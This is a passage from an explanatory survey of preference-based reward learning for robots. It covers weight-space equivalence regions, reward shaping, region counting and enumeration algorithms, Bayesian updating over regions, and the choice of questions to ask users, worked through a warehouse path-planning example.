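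Brown and Niekum used these cones to work out which demonstrations a teacher should give. A demonstration contributes inequalities only for the states it visits, so the weights consistent with it form a cone that contains the policy's cone and may be larger. In their grid, a demonstration that starts in the top right cell gives exactly the policy's cone. Another demonstration gives only w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0, a cone about twice as wide, which includes weights for a user who dislikes both colours equally.

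Their method assumes that the teacher knows the true reward and wants to teach the policy with as few demonstrations as possible. It first computes all the one-step inequalities, then uses linear programming to find and discard each one that the remaining inequalities already imply. It then lists candidate demonstrations and repeatedly picks the one that adds the most missing inequalities.

An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes, picks the demonstrations that most reduce the cone's volume, which it estimates by random sampling. Brown and Niekum compared it with the new method on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, using single state–action pairs as demonstrations. With ten million samples, the earlier method chose 8.5 pairs on average in nearly three hours, and the learner then acted wrongly in 18.6% of states. The new method chose 17.2 pairs in about a second, and the learner acted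 wrongly in 0.7% of states.

Borders between regions cause part of the older method's trouble. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in one state, each must be at least as good as the other, so the two inequalities together form an equation. The cone of possible weights collapses to a flat sheet with zero volume, and the method stops, even though the sheet still contains many different weights.

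A guarantee in the same paper can also fail on the cone's border. Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing by planning with any weights in the policy's cone, as long as the resulting reward isn't constant. The weights (0, −1) satisfy both of the grid's inequalities and give a reward that isn't constant, but under them the robot may wander over white cells forever without penalty, which would be a large loss for a teacher who wanted the task finished. The guarantee does hold inside the cone, where every suboptimal action is strictly worse.

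The greedy choice doesn't always find the smallest set of demonstrations, and perhaps no fast method does. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that optimal teaching is NP-hard for a related learner that copies actions without inferring a reward. No known method solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem quickly.

### Shaping: rewards that differ by a potential

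If rewards don't have to be weighted sums of a few features, there are many more ways for two of them to lead to the same behaviour. The best-known family comes from reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to help a robot learn faster. Careless shaping changes what is optimal. Klassen's slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does best to go round in circles. Klassen quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learning system went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

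Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the bicycle example, where γ = 1, potentials that rise by 3 per step towards the goal add 3 for a step forward and subtract 3 for a step back, so going in circles gains nothing.

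The proof sums the shaping terms over time. After discounting, step t adds γᵗ⁺¹·Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗ·Φ(sₜ), and the first term of each step cancels the second term of the next. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the robot's starting state and not on its actions. (If the task can end, the potential of the final state has to be zero.) Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total from a given state by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of policies from that state and the gaps between them.

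Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. More changes are safe for a single known environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes exactly which ones. A new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one if each state s can be given a number Ψ(s) such that the expected new reward plus γ·Ψ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. A designer can therefore lower the reward for a suboptimal action by any amount without changing the optimal policies. Like moving within an equivalence region, this may change the ranking of the suboptimal policies.

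If a user's reward is a weighted sum of features, adding a shaping term keeps it in that form only if the term is itself a weighted sum of those features. Suppose there is no discounting and one of the warehouse robot's features is the number of metres each move brings it closer to the exit. If the robot starts 50 metres away, this feature totals 50 on every path that reaches the exit, so its weight doesn't affect the choice of path, as with the loading bay. The original features don't allow this kind of shaping, because no change in the weights for time, zone 1 and zone 2 adds the same amount to all four paths.

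Skalse and colleagues work out how much shaping other restrictions on the reward allow. If the reward depends on the state and the action, and these determine the next state, all shaping is still possible. If the reward depends only on the state, most tasks allow less shaping. A constant potential k still works in a task that never ends, where it adds (γ − 1)·k to every state's reward.

In Brown and Niekum's grid, the task ends, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal behaviour. The weights (−1, −3) lie inside the cone, and the robot takes the detour. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every cell gives (−2, −4), which lies outside it. Each extra step now reduces the total reward so much that the robot cuts through the grey cell.

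## How many regions there are and how to find them

Grouping weights by their best path turns infinitely many hypotheses about a user into a finite list. The warehouse's list has only four entries, but it can grow quickly as users mark more zones. Suppose a robot passes 20 zones in a row and can drive through or around each one. Driving through zone i saves sᵢ seconds per unit, so the user wants that shortcut if wᵢ is below sᵢ. The 20 choices are independent, so they produce 2²⁰ equivalence regions, or about a million. The specifications that Wilde and colleagues used in their 2019 experiments had 26, 41 and 52 constraints.

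A long list of regions doesn't always take many questions to narrow down. In this example, a user who made no mistakes could identify their region with 20 answers, one per zone. But a learner that stores a separate probability for every region, as the 2019 method does, would have to store a million probabilities.

### Why counting the regions is hard

Wilde and colleagues proved that even counting a path planner's regions is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class #P. These problems ask how many solutions something has, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A fast algorithm for counting regions could therefore be used to quickly find whether any solution exists, which would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P = NP is false.

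Their proof starts from the problem of counting the simple paths between two points on a map, which Leslie Valiant showed to be this hard in 1979. A simple path visits no point twice, and finding one is easy. The researchers give every edge of the map its own weight, as if the user had marked each aisle as a separate zone. Suppose it would take 300 seconds to drive down every aisle once. Pick any simple path, set the weights of its aisles to 0 and set all other weights to 300. The chosen path's driving time and weights then add up to at most 300. Every other simple path between the same two points uses at least one aisle outside the chosen path, so its sum is more than 300.

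Every simple path is therefore the only optimum for some weights, and it stays optimal if those weights change slightly, so its region has nonzero volume. There are exactly as many regions as simple paths, so a fast way to count regions would also be a fast way to count simple paths.

The proof requires one weight for every edge and an upper limit on the weights at least as high as the total driving time. It does not cover cases where a user marks two or three zones on a large map.

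### How many regions a few weights produce

With a single weight w, the cost of each path is a straight line, a + b·w. The lowest line at each value of w belongs to the best path, so the regions are intervals. An argument that cuts paths in half gives the upper bound on the number of intervals, which Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, trace to work by Gusfield in 1980.

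Let T(L) be the largest possible number of regions when paths have at most L edges. Such a path has a midpoint, with at most about L/2 edges on each side. For a fixed midpoint, the best path changes only when the best route to the midpoint or the best route from it changes. Neither half returns to a route it has left, because each route is optimal on a single interval. So each midpoint contributes at most 2·T(L/2) paths, and a map with n points has n possible midpoints:

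T(L) ≤ 2n·T(L/2).

Halving n edges down to one takes about log₂ n steps, which gives a bound of (2n)^(log₂ n), or n^(log₂ n + 1).

Carstensen showed in 1983 that some maps come close to this limit, with n^(c·log n) regions for some constant c. Mulmuley and Shah simplified the construction in 2001. Each round of the construction multiplies the number of points by a constant but the number of regions by about n. The number of regions grows faster than any polynomial, but Nemesch and colleagues overstate this growth when they call it exponential. For 1,024 points, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

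A warehouse floor without bridges is a planar graph, meaning its aisles meet only at junctions. Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that planar graphs have only polynomially many regions. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan disproved this by replacing the crossing edges in Mulmuley and Shah's construction with planar networks that behave the same way.

The upper bound grows with the number of weights. Barth, Funke and Proissl (2022) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Number of Extreme Shortest Paths* that, for any fixed number d of cost types, at most n^(O(log^(d−1) n)) paths have regions of full dimension. The warehouse has d = 3, because time counts as a cost type even though its weight is fixed.

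These bounds allow features to take very large or finely graded values. Wilde and colleagues instead use a map with 5,185 points and count how many edges of each zone a path uses. A simple path on that map has at most 5,184 edges, so each count is between 0 and 5,184. Among paths with the same count, only the fastest can be optimal, so a user who marks one zone creates at most 5,185 regions. The general formula would allow more than 10⁴⁵. With k zones, the same reasoning gives a limit of 5,185ᵏ, which is useful for one or two zones but not for 26.

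Some other planning problems have far fewer regions. One is finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between workstations. With n points, m possible links and one weight, the worst-case number of regions is between m·log n and m·n^(1/3), up to constant factors (*A Stronger Lower Bound on Parametric Minimum Spanning Trees*, 2021). *Multi-parametric matroids* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all the regions for spanning trees with several objectives.

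### Exact search with one weight

Suppose the warehouse user minds both zones equally, so that w1 = w2 = w. The costs are then 60 for path A, 40 + 2w for B, 30 + 3w for C and 20 + 5w for D, with w between 0 and 20. An exact search finds the regions as follows:

1. Run the planner at both ends. D is best at w = 0 and A is best at w = 20.
2. Find the weight at which D and A tie. Solving 20 + 5w = 60 gives w = 8.
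3. Run the planner at w = 8. It returns C, which costs 54 instead of 60, so C joins the list.
4. Repeat for D and C, which tie at w = 5 with a cost of 45. The planner finds nothing cheaper, so this is a border.
5. Repeat for C and A, which tie at w = 10 with a cost of 60. B also costs 60 there, but no path costs less, so this is a border too.

One run at each tie is enough because regions are convex. For example, D is optimal at both 0 and 5, so it is optimal everywhere in between.

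Nemesch and colleagues note that researchers in two fields invented this search independently. It is known as the Eisner–Severance method in parametric optimisation and as dichotomic search in multi-objective optimisation. To find B regions, it needs at least 2B − 1 planner runs, which gives the five runs above. It can need up to 3B − 2, because the planner may return a path that is optimal at only one weight.

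In *Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph*, Sriraman, Barton and colleagues (2026) avoid such paths by changing how the shortest-path algorithm breaks ties. Among equally short paths, it picks the one whose length rises fastest or slowest with the weight, depending on which side of the tie it is exploring. For k regions on a graph with |E| edges and |V| points, the total time is proportional to k·|E|·log|V|. The search is therefore fast if there are few regions, but it would still take too long on Carstensen's maps.

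Bachtler, Fritz and Ruzika (2026) take a different approach in *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points*. They start from a solution that is best on one objective and repeatedly move to the neighbouring solution with the best trade-off. This works only if neighbours are defined so that the search can't get stuck or skip a region. They prove that this condition holds for spanning trees when neighbours differ by one link, and that the search then takes polynomial time.

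### Exact search with several weights

With two objectives, the options can be ordered from best on one to best on the other, and each neighbouring pair determines the next weight to try. With three objectives, there is no such order. Przybylski and colleagues give an assignment problem in which the options that are best on a single objective have costs (11, 11, 14), (15, 9, 17) and (19, 14, 10). All three tie only at multiples of the weights (−1, 40, 28), so at least one weight is always negative. A direct extension of the two-objective search would stop there and miss a fourth option, (13, 16, 11), which has the lowest weighted cost, 62, at weights (1, 1, 3).

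Weight set decomposition solves this by checking borders. The method draws provisional regions as if the options found so far were the only ones. If it had found only A and D in the warehouse, it would draw a single border along the line 2·w1 + 3·w2 = 40. A one-weight search along that line would find C at one end, (20, 0), and B at the other, (0, 40/3). The method would then redraw the regions with all four paths and check the new borders. Provisional regions can only shrink as more options are found, so the list is complete once the method has confirmed every border.

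With four objectives, the borders are two-dimensional, and the original method by Przybylski, Gandibleux and Ehrgott must solve a three-objective problem on each border. Nemesch and colleagues report that, with three objectives, a later algorithm finds B regions in at most on the order of B² planner runs.

The dual Benson method checks corners instead. In the picture of cost sheets above the square, the lowest known sheets form a roof with flat pieces. The method runs the planner at each corner of the roof. If a path costs less than the roof's height there, the method adds that path's sheet and updates the roof. Because all the costs are linear, if no path costs less than the roof at any corner of a flat piece, none does anywhere on that piece.

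In the warehouse, running the planner at the four corners of the square finds all four paths: D at (0, 0), C at (20, 0), B at (0, 20) and A at (20, 20). The finished roof has six more corners, and running the planner once at each confirms them.

According to Przybylski and colleagues, Bökler and Mutzel proved in 2015 that this method runs in output-polynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the sizes of the problem and the resulting list. The guarantee requires a fixed number of objectives and a planner that solves each weighted sum exactly in polynomial time. Fixing the number of objectives matters because the number of corners in the weight space can grow exponentially with it. If each of 52 weights has its own upper and lower limit, the space has 2⁵² corners, or about 4.5 quadrillion, even if one path is best everywhere.

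In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a convex coverage set plays the same role as the list of paths. It is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every allowed weight vector. Optimistic linear support finds such a set. It also checks corners, but starts with the one where an undiscovered policy could bring the largest improvement.

In the one-weight warehouse search, after finding D at w = 0, C at w = 8 and A at w = 20, the method still has to check the ties at 5 and 10. Each path's cost is linear in w and is at least 54 at w = 8 and 60 at w = 20, so it is at least 55 at w = 10. The best known cost there is 60, so an undiscovered path could be at most 5 seconds better. At w = 5 the best known cost is 45 and the lower bound is 41.25, a smaller gap of 3.75 seconds, so the method checks w = 10 first. Even if it stopped before either check, the best known path at each weight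 would be within 5 seconds of optimal.

All these exact methods need a solver that finds the optimum. Reinforcement learning often returns a policy that is only nearly optimal, so a method using it may wrongly confirm a corner where a better policy exists.

*Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Helfrich, Ruzika and Thielen, 2023) adapts the dual Benson method to work with an approximate solver. The adapted method rounds the weights to a grid and returns a list of options. If the solver's solutions are within a factor α of the optimum, the list includes an option within a factor (1 + ε)·α of the optimum for every weight vector. For a fixed number of objectives and a fixed ε, the list has polynomial size even when the exact list doesn't.

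A robot can also check whether one path has a region without finding the others. *On Hierarchical Search and Preference-Based Routing in Transportation Networks*, a doctoral dissertation, describes a test that alternates between a linear program and a shortest-path search. For path E, which costs 45 + w1 + 2·w2, the test might first try the weights (20, 20). The planner returns A, so E can be optimal only if w1 + 2·w2 ≤ 15. The test then tries (0, 0), which satisfies that condition. The planner returns D, which adds the condition w1 + w2 ≥ 25. Together the conditions require w2 ≤ −10, which is impossible, so two planner runs prove that E is never optimal.

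### Sampling and missed regions

Robot-learning researchers usually estimate the list of regions by drawing weight vectors at random, running the planner on each and keeping the distinct paths. This method is easy to program, works with any number of weights and needs only one planner run per sample, but it doesn't show when the list is complete. Wilde and colleagues use sampling because finding all the regions is intractable, but they don't report how many samples they drew or analyse which regions they might have missed.

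If a region covers a share v of the weight space, a uniformly random sample misses it with probability 1 − v, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − v)ᴺ:

| Region | Share | Chance of missing it with 50 samples | Chance of missing it with 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, weights up to 20 | 8.3% | 1.3% | almost zero | 35 |
| D, weights up to 40 | 2.1% | 35% | almost zero | 143 |
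| A small region | 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 2,995 |

Raising the upper limit on the weights makes D much easier to miss. Sampling also misses more regions when there are more of them. If the 20 shortcuts split the weight space into 2²⁰ equal regions, 10,000 samples would land in fewer than 1% of them.

A missed region can mislead a learner that treats its list as complete. Suppose the robot has found only A, B and C, and the user's weights are (2, 3). The user's costs are 60 for A, 44 for B, 39 for C and 33 for D. The robot never shows D, and the user prefers C to both A and B. The probabilities of the listed regions must sum to 1, so more answers make the robot almost certain that the user belongs in C's region. The robot can't detect the mistake from the answers, because they all fit that conclusion, but the user loses 6 seconds on every trip. Wilde and colleagues prove that their learner eventually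 finds the user's region, but the proof assumes a complete list.

With two weights, missing a tiny region does little harm. A user's loss from getting the wrong one of two paths is zero on the line where the paths tie and grows in proportion to the distance from that line. A region that covers 0.1% of the square has an area of 0.4, so no point in it can be more than about 0.7 from another region. If it is the only region missing, and its path differs from its neighbours' by at most two units in zone 1 and three in zone 2, a user in it loses less than 3 seconds. With many weights, missing a tiny region can do much more harm. A region that spans half the range of each of 26 weights covers only one 67-millionth of the space, so sampling will almost certainly miss it, yet it may contain users far from any border who would lose a lot.

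One way to check for missed regions is to draw a fresh batch of samples. If 1,000 new samples produce no new path, any missed regions together cover less than about 0.3% of the weight space, with 95% confidence. This limits their volume but not the probability that the user's weights lie in one of them.

The robot can also sample again as it learns. Once the user with weights (2, 3) has chosen C over A and B, D's region makes up 15% of the weights that fit those answers, compared with 8.3% of the whole square. Another 50 samples from those weights would have only a 0.03% chance of missing D. If the user might have made mistakes, the robot can sample from its updated probability distribution over the weights instead.

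## Learning which region a user is in

If a user never makes mistakes, the number of questions a robot needs depends on how many possibilities it has to tell apart. A series of n yes-or-no answers has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so the robot needs at least 2 answers to pick one of the warehouse's four equivalence regions and at least 4 to pick one of its 16 ranking cells. Narrowing each weight down to an interval 0.1 wide means picking one of 200 × 200 = 40,000 squares, which takes at least 16 answers, since log₂ 40,000 ≈ 15.3.

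Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that trying to identify every parameter can waste questions for this reason. Their method lets a designer decide what the robot has to get right, such as the user's ranking of the options. For the warehouse robot, the best path is enough, and it can find it like this:

| Answers so far | Paths that could still be best | Next question |
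|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | A or B? |
| A over B | A, C | A or C? |
| B over A | B, C, D | B or D? |
| B over A, B over D | B, C | B or C? |
| B over A, D over B | C, D | C or D? |

A user who picks A first has w1 ≥ 10. D is best only when w1 is at most 5, so the robot never has to show this user D and can identify the best path from 2 answers. A user who picks B first has to answer 3 questions, as many as in a knock-out contest between four paths.

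No order of questions about these paths can guarantee finding the user's region within two questions. Each of the six dividing lines cuts through at least one region, so that region stays possible whichever path the user picks. One of the two answers must therefore leave at least three regions possible, and telling three regions apart can take two more questions.

### Ruling out a region with every answer

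Wilde, Kulić and Smith turned this kind of elimination into an algorithm in 2018. The robot starts with a path that breaks none of the user's rules, which is A in the warehouse, and it can drive that path while it waits for answers. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a weight vector that fits all the answers so far and leads to a path the user has not yet seen.
2. Show that path next to the user's current favourite.
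3. Add the inequality that follows from the answer, and keep the preferred path as the favourite.

The robot stops when it can find no more weights of this kind.

The researchers' faster search method tries the smallest weights still possible. For the user with weights (4, 12), these are first (0, 0), where D is best. The user prefers A to D (60 against 64). The smallest remaining weights are then (0, 13⅓), where B is best, and the user prefers B to A. The robot then tries the corner (10, 6⅔), where C is best, and the user prefers B to C. The weights that fit all three answers form an area with corners at (0, 13⅓), (7.5, 8⅓), (10, 10), (10, 20) and (0, 20). B is optimal at all five corners and its region is convex, so B is optimal everywhere in the area and the robot can stop.

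Each answer rules out at least one region. If the user prefers B to A, the answer rules out A's region, because every weight vector there makes A better than B, except where the two tie on the border. A map has finitely many paths, so the robot eventually finishes. An answer often rules out more than one region, as "A over B" rules out the regions of both B and D. But in the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of paths, which can be exponential in the size of the map.

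Ties need a separate argument. If the user says that two paths are equally good, the weights must lie on the line where the two score the same, so the robot has one dimension fewer to search. The published proof also places the weights on the border between the two paths' regions, which isn't always right. A user with weights (8, 8) finds A and D equally good, at 60 each, but the regions of A and D don't touch, and this user's best path is C, at 54. The algorithm still finishes, because the tie still removes a dimension from the search.

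The stopping test is harder in practice because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers. The researchers therefore limited each search to 50 steps. A robot that reaches this limit may have missed a path that could still be best.

### The algorithm with real users

In their 2020 user study, Wilde and colleagues tested a version of this algorithm on 31 people. Most came from the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty, and 10 had used the system before. Participants drew 21 traffic rules on average, then completed up to 20 rounds of choosing between two paths. The screen showed each path's duration and highlighted the zones and other restrictions that the path violated. The facility had many pairs of start and goal locations, so the robot also had to choose which trip to ask about. It sampled five trips at random and picked the one on which the new path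 would save the most time.

Participants chose the new path in 44% of the rounds. At the start, the robot's trips took 1.81 times as long under their rules as with no rules. After the questions, they took 1.55 times as long, which is the 14% gain mentioned earlier.

The gain is in travel time, and some gain was likely because the robot began by treating every rule as strictly as possible, so the answers could only relax the rules. But several paths were often still possible after the last round, and the researchers then used the largest remaining weights, which probably made the gain smaller. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so the study can't show how many of them ended up in the right region. Participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10.

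Four of the 31 participants contradicted themselves under the robot's model. More participants probably made mistakes, because the algorithm can't detect a contradiction on a single trip. It only asks questions to which both answers are still possible. Suppose the user with weights (4, 12) means to choose B over A but clicks on A. The robot then follows the table above and asks about A and C, and the user correctly picks A (60 against 66). The two answers are consistent, so the robot settles on A. The user gets a path with a cost of 60 instead of 48, and the robot will never offer B again. Even a user with an accuracy of 0.9 has only a 12% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake.

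### Giving each region a probability

Wilde and colleagues dealt with mistakes in 2019 by applying Bayesian updating to the regions instead of ruling them out. When a user prefers path i to path j, each region gets a likelihood:

- p, if i costs no more than j throughout the region;
- 1 − p, if j costs no more than i throughout the region;
- ½, if the dividing plane cuts the region.

After n answers, the probability of region k is

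P(k | answers) = P(k)·L₁(k)·…·Lₙ(k) / Σₘ P(m)·L₁(m)·…·Lₙ(m),

where P(k) is the region's prior probability, Lₜ(k) is its likelihood for answer t, and the sum runs over all regions m. The robot's best guess is the region with the highest probability.

Suppose the four regions start out equally likely, p is 0.9, and the user picks A over B. The dividing line is w1 = 10:

| Region | Position | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
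|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right of the line | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 56% |
| B | Left of the line | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 6% |
| C | On both sides | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 31% |
| D | Left of the line | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 6% |

If the user then picks A over C, the probability of A rises to 88%.

The value of 0.9 is a convention. Wilde and colleagues used it for many of their simulated users, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* calibrates its simulated answers to the same average. People may do worse. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, participants got 17% of comparisons between distances wrong.

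A constant p also treats close calls and easy choices alike. A and B differ by 0.2 seconds for a user with w1 = 10.1 and by 18 seconds for a user with w1 = 19, but the model gives both users a 0.9 probability of picking A. The 2019 model allows a different p for each pair of paths, but not for different weights on the same side of the line. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability depends on how much the two paths differ for the user. *Asking Smarter Questions* combines this model with a probability distribution over the weights, so each weight vector has its own probability of producing each answer. A constant p has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the features.

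### What the ½ rule discards

Wilde and colleagues justify the ½ rule by saying that an answer gives no information about a region that lies on both sides of the line. That isn't quite true. In the warehouse, 71% of C's region by area lies to the right of w1 = 10, so most users in it would prefer A to B. If weights within the region are equally likely, the probability of the answer "A over B" is

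0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1 ≈ 0.66.

Using 0.66 instead of ½ in the update raises C from 31% to 38% and lowers A from 56% to 51%. The error can be larger, because the rule uses ½ even when 99% of a region's area is on one side.

The error also builds up when the robot repeats a question. A user with weights (15, 5), whose best path is C, prefers A to B and would typically choose A in nine answers out of ten. Each answer for A multiplies the odds of A against C by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each answer for B multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so ten typical answers multiply them by about 40. Yet the answers show only that w1 is probably above 10, and A and C are each the best path in half of that part of the square. If the robot asked only this question, it would become almost certain of the wrong path.

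The usual remedy is to keep smaller hypotheses and group them. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010), by Golovin, Krause and Ray, describes the general problem where hypotheses fall into classes and the learner only has to find the right class. The paper accounts for mistaken answers by adding copies of each hypothesis with an answer flipped. In the warehouse, the 16 ranking cells could serve as the smaller hypotheses. No dividing line cuts a cell, so the likelihood of each answer given a cell is always p or 1 − p. Summing the cell probabilities in each region gives the probability of that region's path.

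The drawback is having more hypotheses to track. With path E on the map, the robot would need 31 cells for four regions. It could instead keep a random sample of weight vectors and group them by their best path, which avoids the ½ rule without listing the cells. The rule also doesn't matter if every region is a single point, as with the robot parked between two workstations, because a line can't split a point. In his thesis, Wilde notes that the method is then equivalent to the one by Sadigh and colleagues, which works with the weights directly.

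### When the robot finds the right region

Wilde and colleagues state that the probability of the robot's best guess being in the right region converges to 1, under these conditions:

- The user's accuracy is above ½ for every pair of paths, and so is the robot's estimate of it.
- The robot has a complete list of regions.
- The robot keeps comparing the user's best path with others, so that every wrong region lies wholly on the losing side in infinitely many of these comparisons.

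The proof begins with a single pair of paths. If a user with accuracy p has given k correct answers out of n, the odds in favour of the correct side are (p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ. The exponent is the lead of correct answers over wrong ones, which grows without limit when p is above ½, and grows faster when p is higher. With p = 0.9, the probability of the correct side passes 99% at a lead of 3, which takes about four answers on average. With p = 0.6, it takes a lead of 12, or about 60 answers. The result does not guarantee how fast the robot learns, and Wilde adds that learning is slow when most of the dividing planes cut the user's own region.

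Repeating questions is essential because, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out, noisy answers can leave some chance of error even after a learner has used every available test once. But repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the user with weights (4, 12) dislikes path B because it has a blind corner, and the robot's features don't include blind corners. The user will reject B every time, so their accuracy when comparing A with B is close to 0, and asking again only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

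The proof also has a gap, because it moves from pairs to regions without accounting for the ½ rule. Suppose the robot asks the user with weights (15, 5) about A and B ten times for every time it compares C with each of the other paths. The comparisons with C continue forever, so the conditions hold. But the questions about A and B raise the odds of A faster than the comparisons with C lower them, so the robot becomes certain of A.

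This can't happen if every question includes the user's best path and the robot has the right value of p. A line between the best path and another path never cuts the best path's region, so on average no other region becomes more likely relative to it. The 2019 algorithm comes close to including the best path in every question, because it always includes the path the user chose last. Once the robot has shown the best path, the user's last choice will often be that path.

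Overestimating a user's accuracy can still lead the robot to favour a wrong region. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but the robot assumes 90%. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones multiply the right region's probability by 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0005, before rescaling. The probability of a region that the line cuts every time is multiplied by 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, so its odds against the right region roughly double. If the robot assumed 80%, the right region would gain instead. This fits the researchers' simulations, in which an estimate off by 0.1 made little difference.

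### Equal regions or equal weights

The worked update gave each region a prior of 25%. A learner could instead treat all weights in the square as equally likely, so that each region's prior is its share of the area. The choice of prior and the treatment of cut regions together give four possible results for the answer "A over B":

| Prior | Likelihood of the cut region | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
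| Equal for each region | ½ | 56% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Equal for each region | By area | 51% | 6% | 38% | 6% |
| Uniform over weights | ½ | 51% | 7% | 40% | 2% |
| Uniform over weights | By area | 45% | 6% | 47% | 2% |

The first learner's best guess is A, and the last learner's is C. Changing only one of the two assumptions doesn't change the best guess.

The main problem with equal priors for regions is that they depend on which paths exist. Suppose a new aisle creates a path G that takes 49 seconds and drives one unit in zone 1. G is best for users with w1 between 9 and 11 and a large enough w2, and these weights cover about 5% of the square. There are now five regions, so each has a prior of 20%. The probability that the user wants to cut through zone 1 but not zone 2 rises from 25% (path B) to 40% (B or G), although the user's priorities have not changed. A map with many slightly different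 shortcuts through one zone would make the robot expect, before asking anything, that the user wants one of them.

A uniform prior over weights doesn't have this problem, since opening an aisle doesn't change how the robot spreads probability over the weights. But the prior depends on the scale and upper limit of the weights, which are often just as arbitrary. If the limit on both weights were 40 instead of 20, the last learner in the table would put A at 72% and C at 24%, so its best guess would change to A. The 2018 algorithm sets the limit to the travel time of the path that breaks no rules. In the warehouse that limit is 60, which would raise A to about 82%.

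Equal priors make more sense when the robot knows little about realistic weights and must not overlook a path because its region is small. They give D a 25% chance whatever the limit, while a uniform prior over weights gives D only its region's small share of the square. A prior over weights makes more sense when there is a reason to choose a particular scale and limit, or when the robot has to use what it learns on more than one map. Records of earlier users' choices would be better than either, because they could show which trade-offs people make.

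The prior matters less as the user answers more questions. If the robot's next question is about A and C, the first and last learners in the table agree again on which is most likely, whichever path the user picks. After "A over C", they give A a probability of 88% and 81%. After "C over A", they give C a probability of 66% and 85%.

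## Choosing the next question

Working out by hand which question to ask after each answer is easy with four paths, but with thousands of regions the robot needs a rule that scores every possible question. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so most methods greedily pick the question with the highest score now and ignore the questions that will follow. These methods differ mainly in the quantity they try to reduce.

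### Volume and entropy

Sadigh and colleagues try to shrink the volume of plausible weights. The robot keeps a probability for every weight vector and multiplies it by the likelihood of each answer. If the robot skips the usual rescaling, the probabilities no longer sum to 1, and the missing amount is the volume removed. Suppose the robot expects the user to pick path A with probability m. The answer "A" would leave a total of m, and the other answer would leave 1 − m, so on average the question removes

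1 − m² − (1 − m)².

The score is largest, at 0.50, when m is ½. If all weights in the warehouse square are equally likely and the user's accuracy is 0.9, a question about A and B scores 0.50 because the line w1 = 10 halves the square. A question about A and D scores 0.46 because its line splits the square into one third and two thirds.

*Asking Easy Questions* identifies a flaw in this score. Suppose the robot shows the user two routes with identical features. The user can only guess, so m is ½ and the question gets the highest possible score. After ten such questions, the robot would calculate that it had removed 99.9% of the volume, but it would have learned nothing. The paper proves that a question with identical options is always a global optimum of volume removal. It concludes that the method works in practice only because numerical optimisers tend to stop at other, local optima. Even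 then, the user may have to choose between options that are hard to tell apart, such as a robot arm moving at 4.9 metres per second and one moving at 5.1.

The paper's alternative is to maximise information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the weights. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The information gain of a question equals

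(entropy of the answer, as the robot predicts it) − (average entropy of the answer once the weights are known).

The second term measures how unsure the user would be about the answer. It is 1 bit when the two routes are identical, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question that divides the plausible weights in half and that every user can answer with certainty has an information gain of 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

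If the user's accuracy is the same for every question, both rules pick the question whose answer is hardest for the robot to predict, because the second term is constant. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, it is always 0.47 bits. The rules can pick different questions when some are harder for the user than others, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 random weight vectors, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal. Giving the simulated users an "about equal" option helped volume removal, but it was still slower. The researchers then tested both methods with 15 people on two of the simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated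 tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* also gives a stopping rule, which assigns each question a cost in bits and stops when even the best question would gain less than it costs. The rule counts information about the weights, even when that information can't affect the robot's choice of path. Suppose the robot already knows that the user's best path is B. The line between C and D, w1 = 5, still divides B's region into parts of 53% and 47%, so an error-free answer about C and D would gain almost one bit. If the question cost less than that, the robot would keep asking, although no answer could change the path it takes.

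### Removing regions

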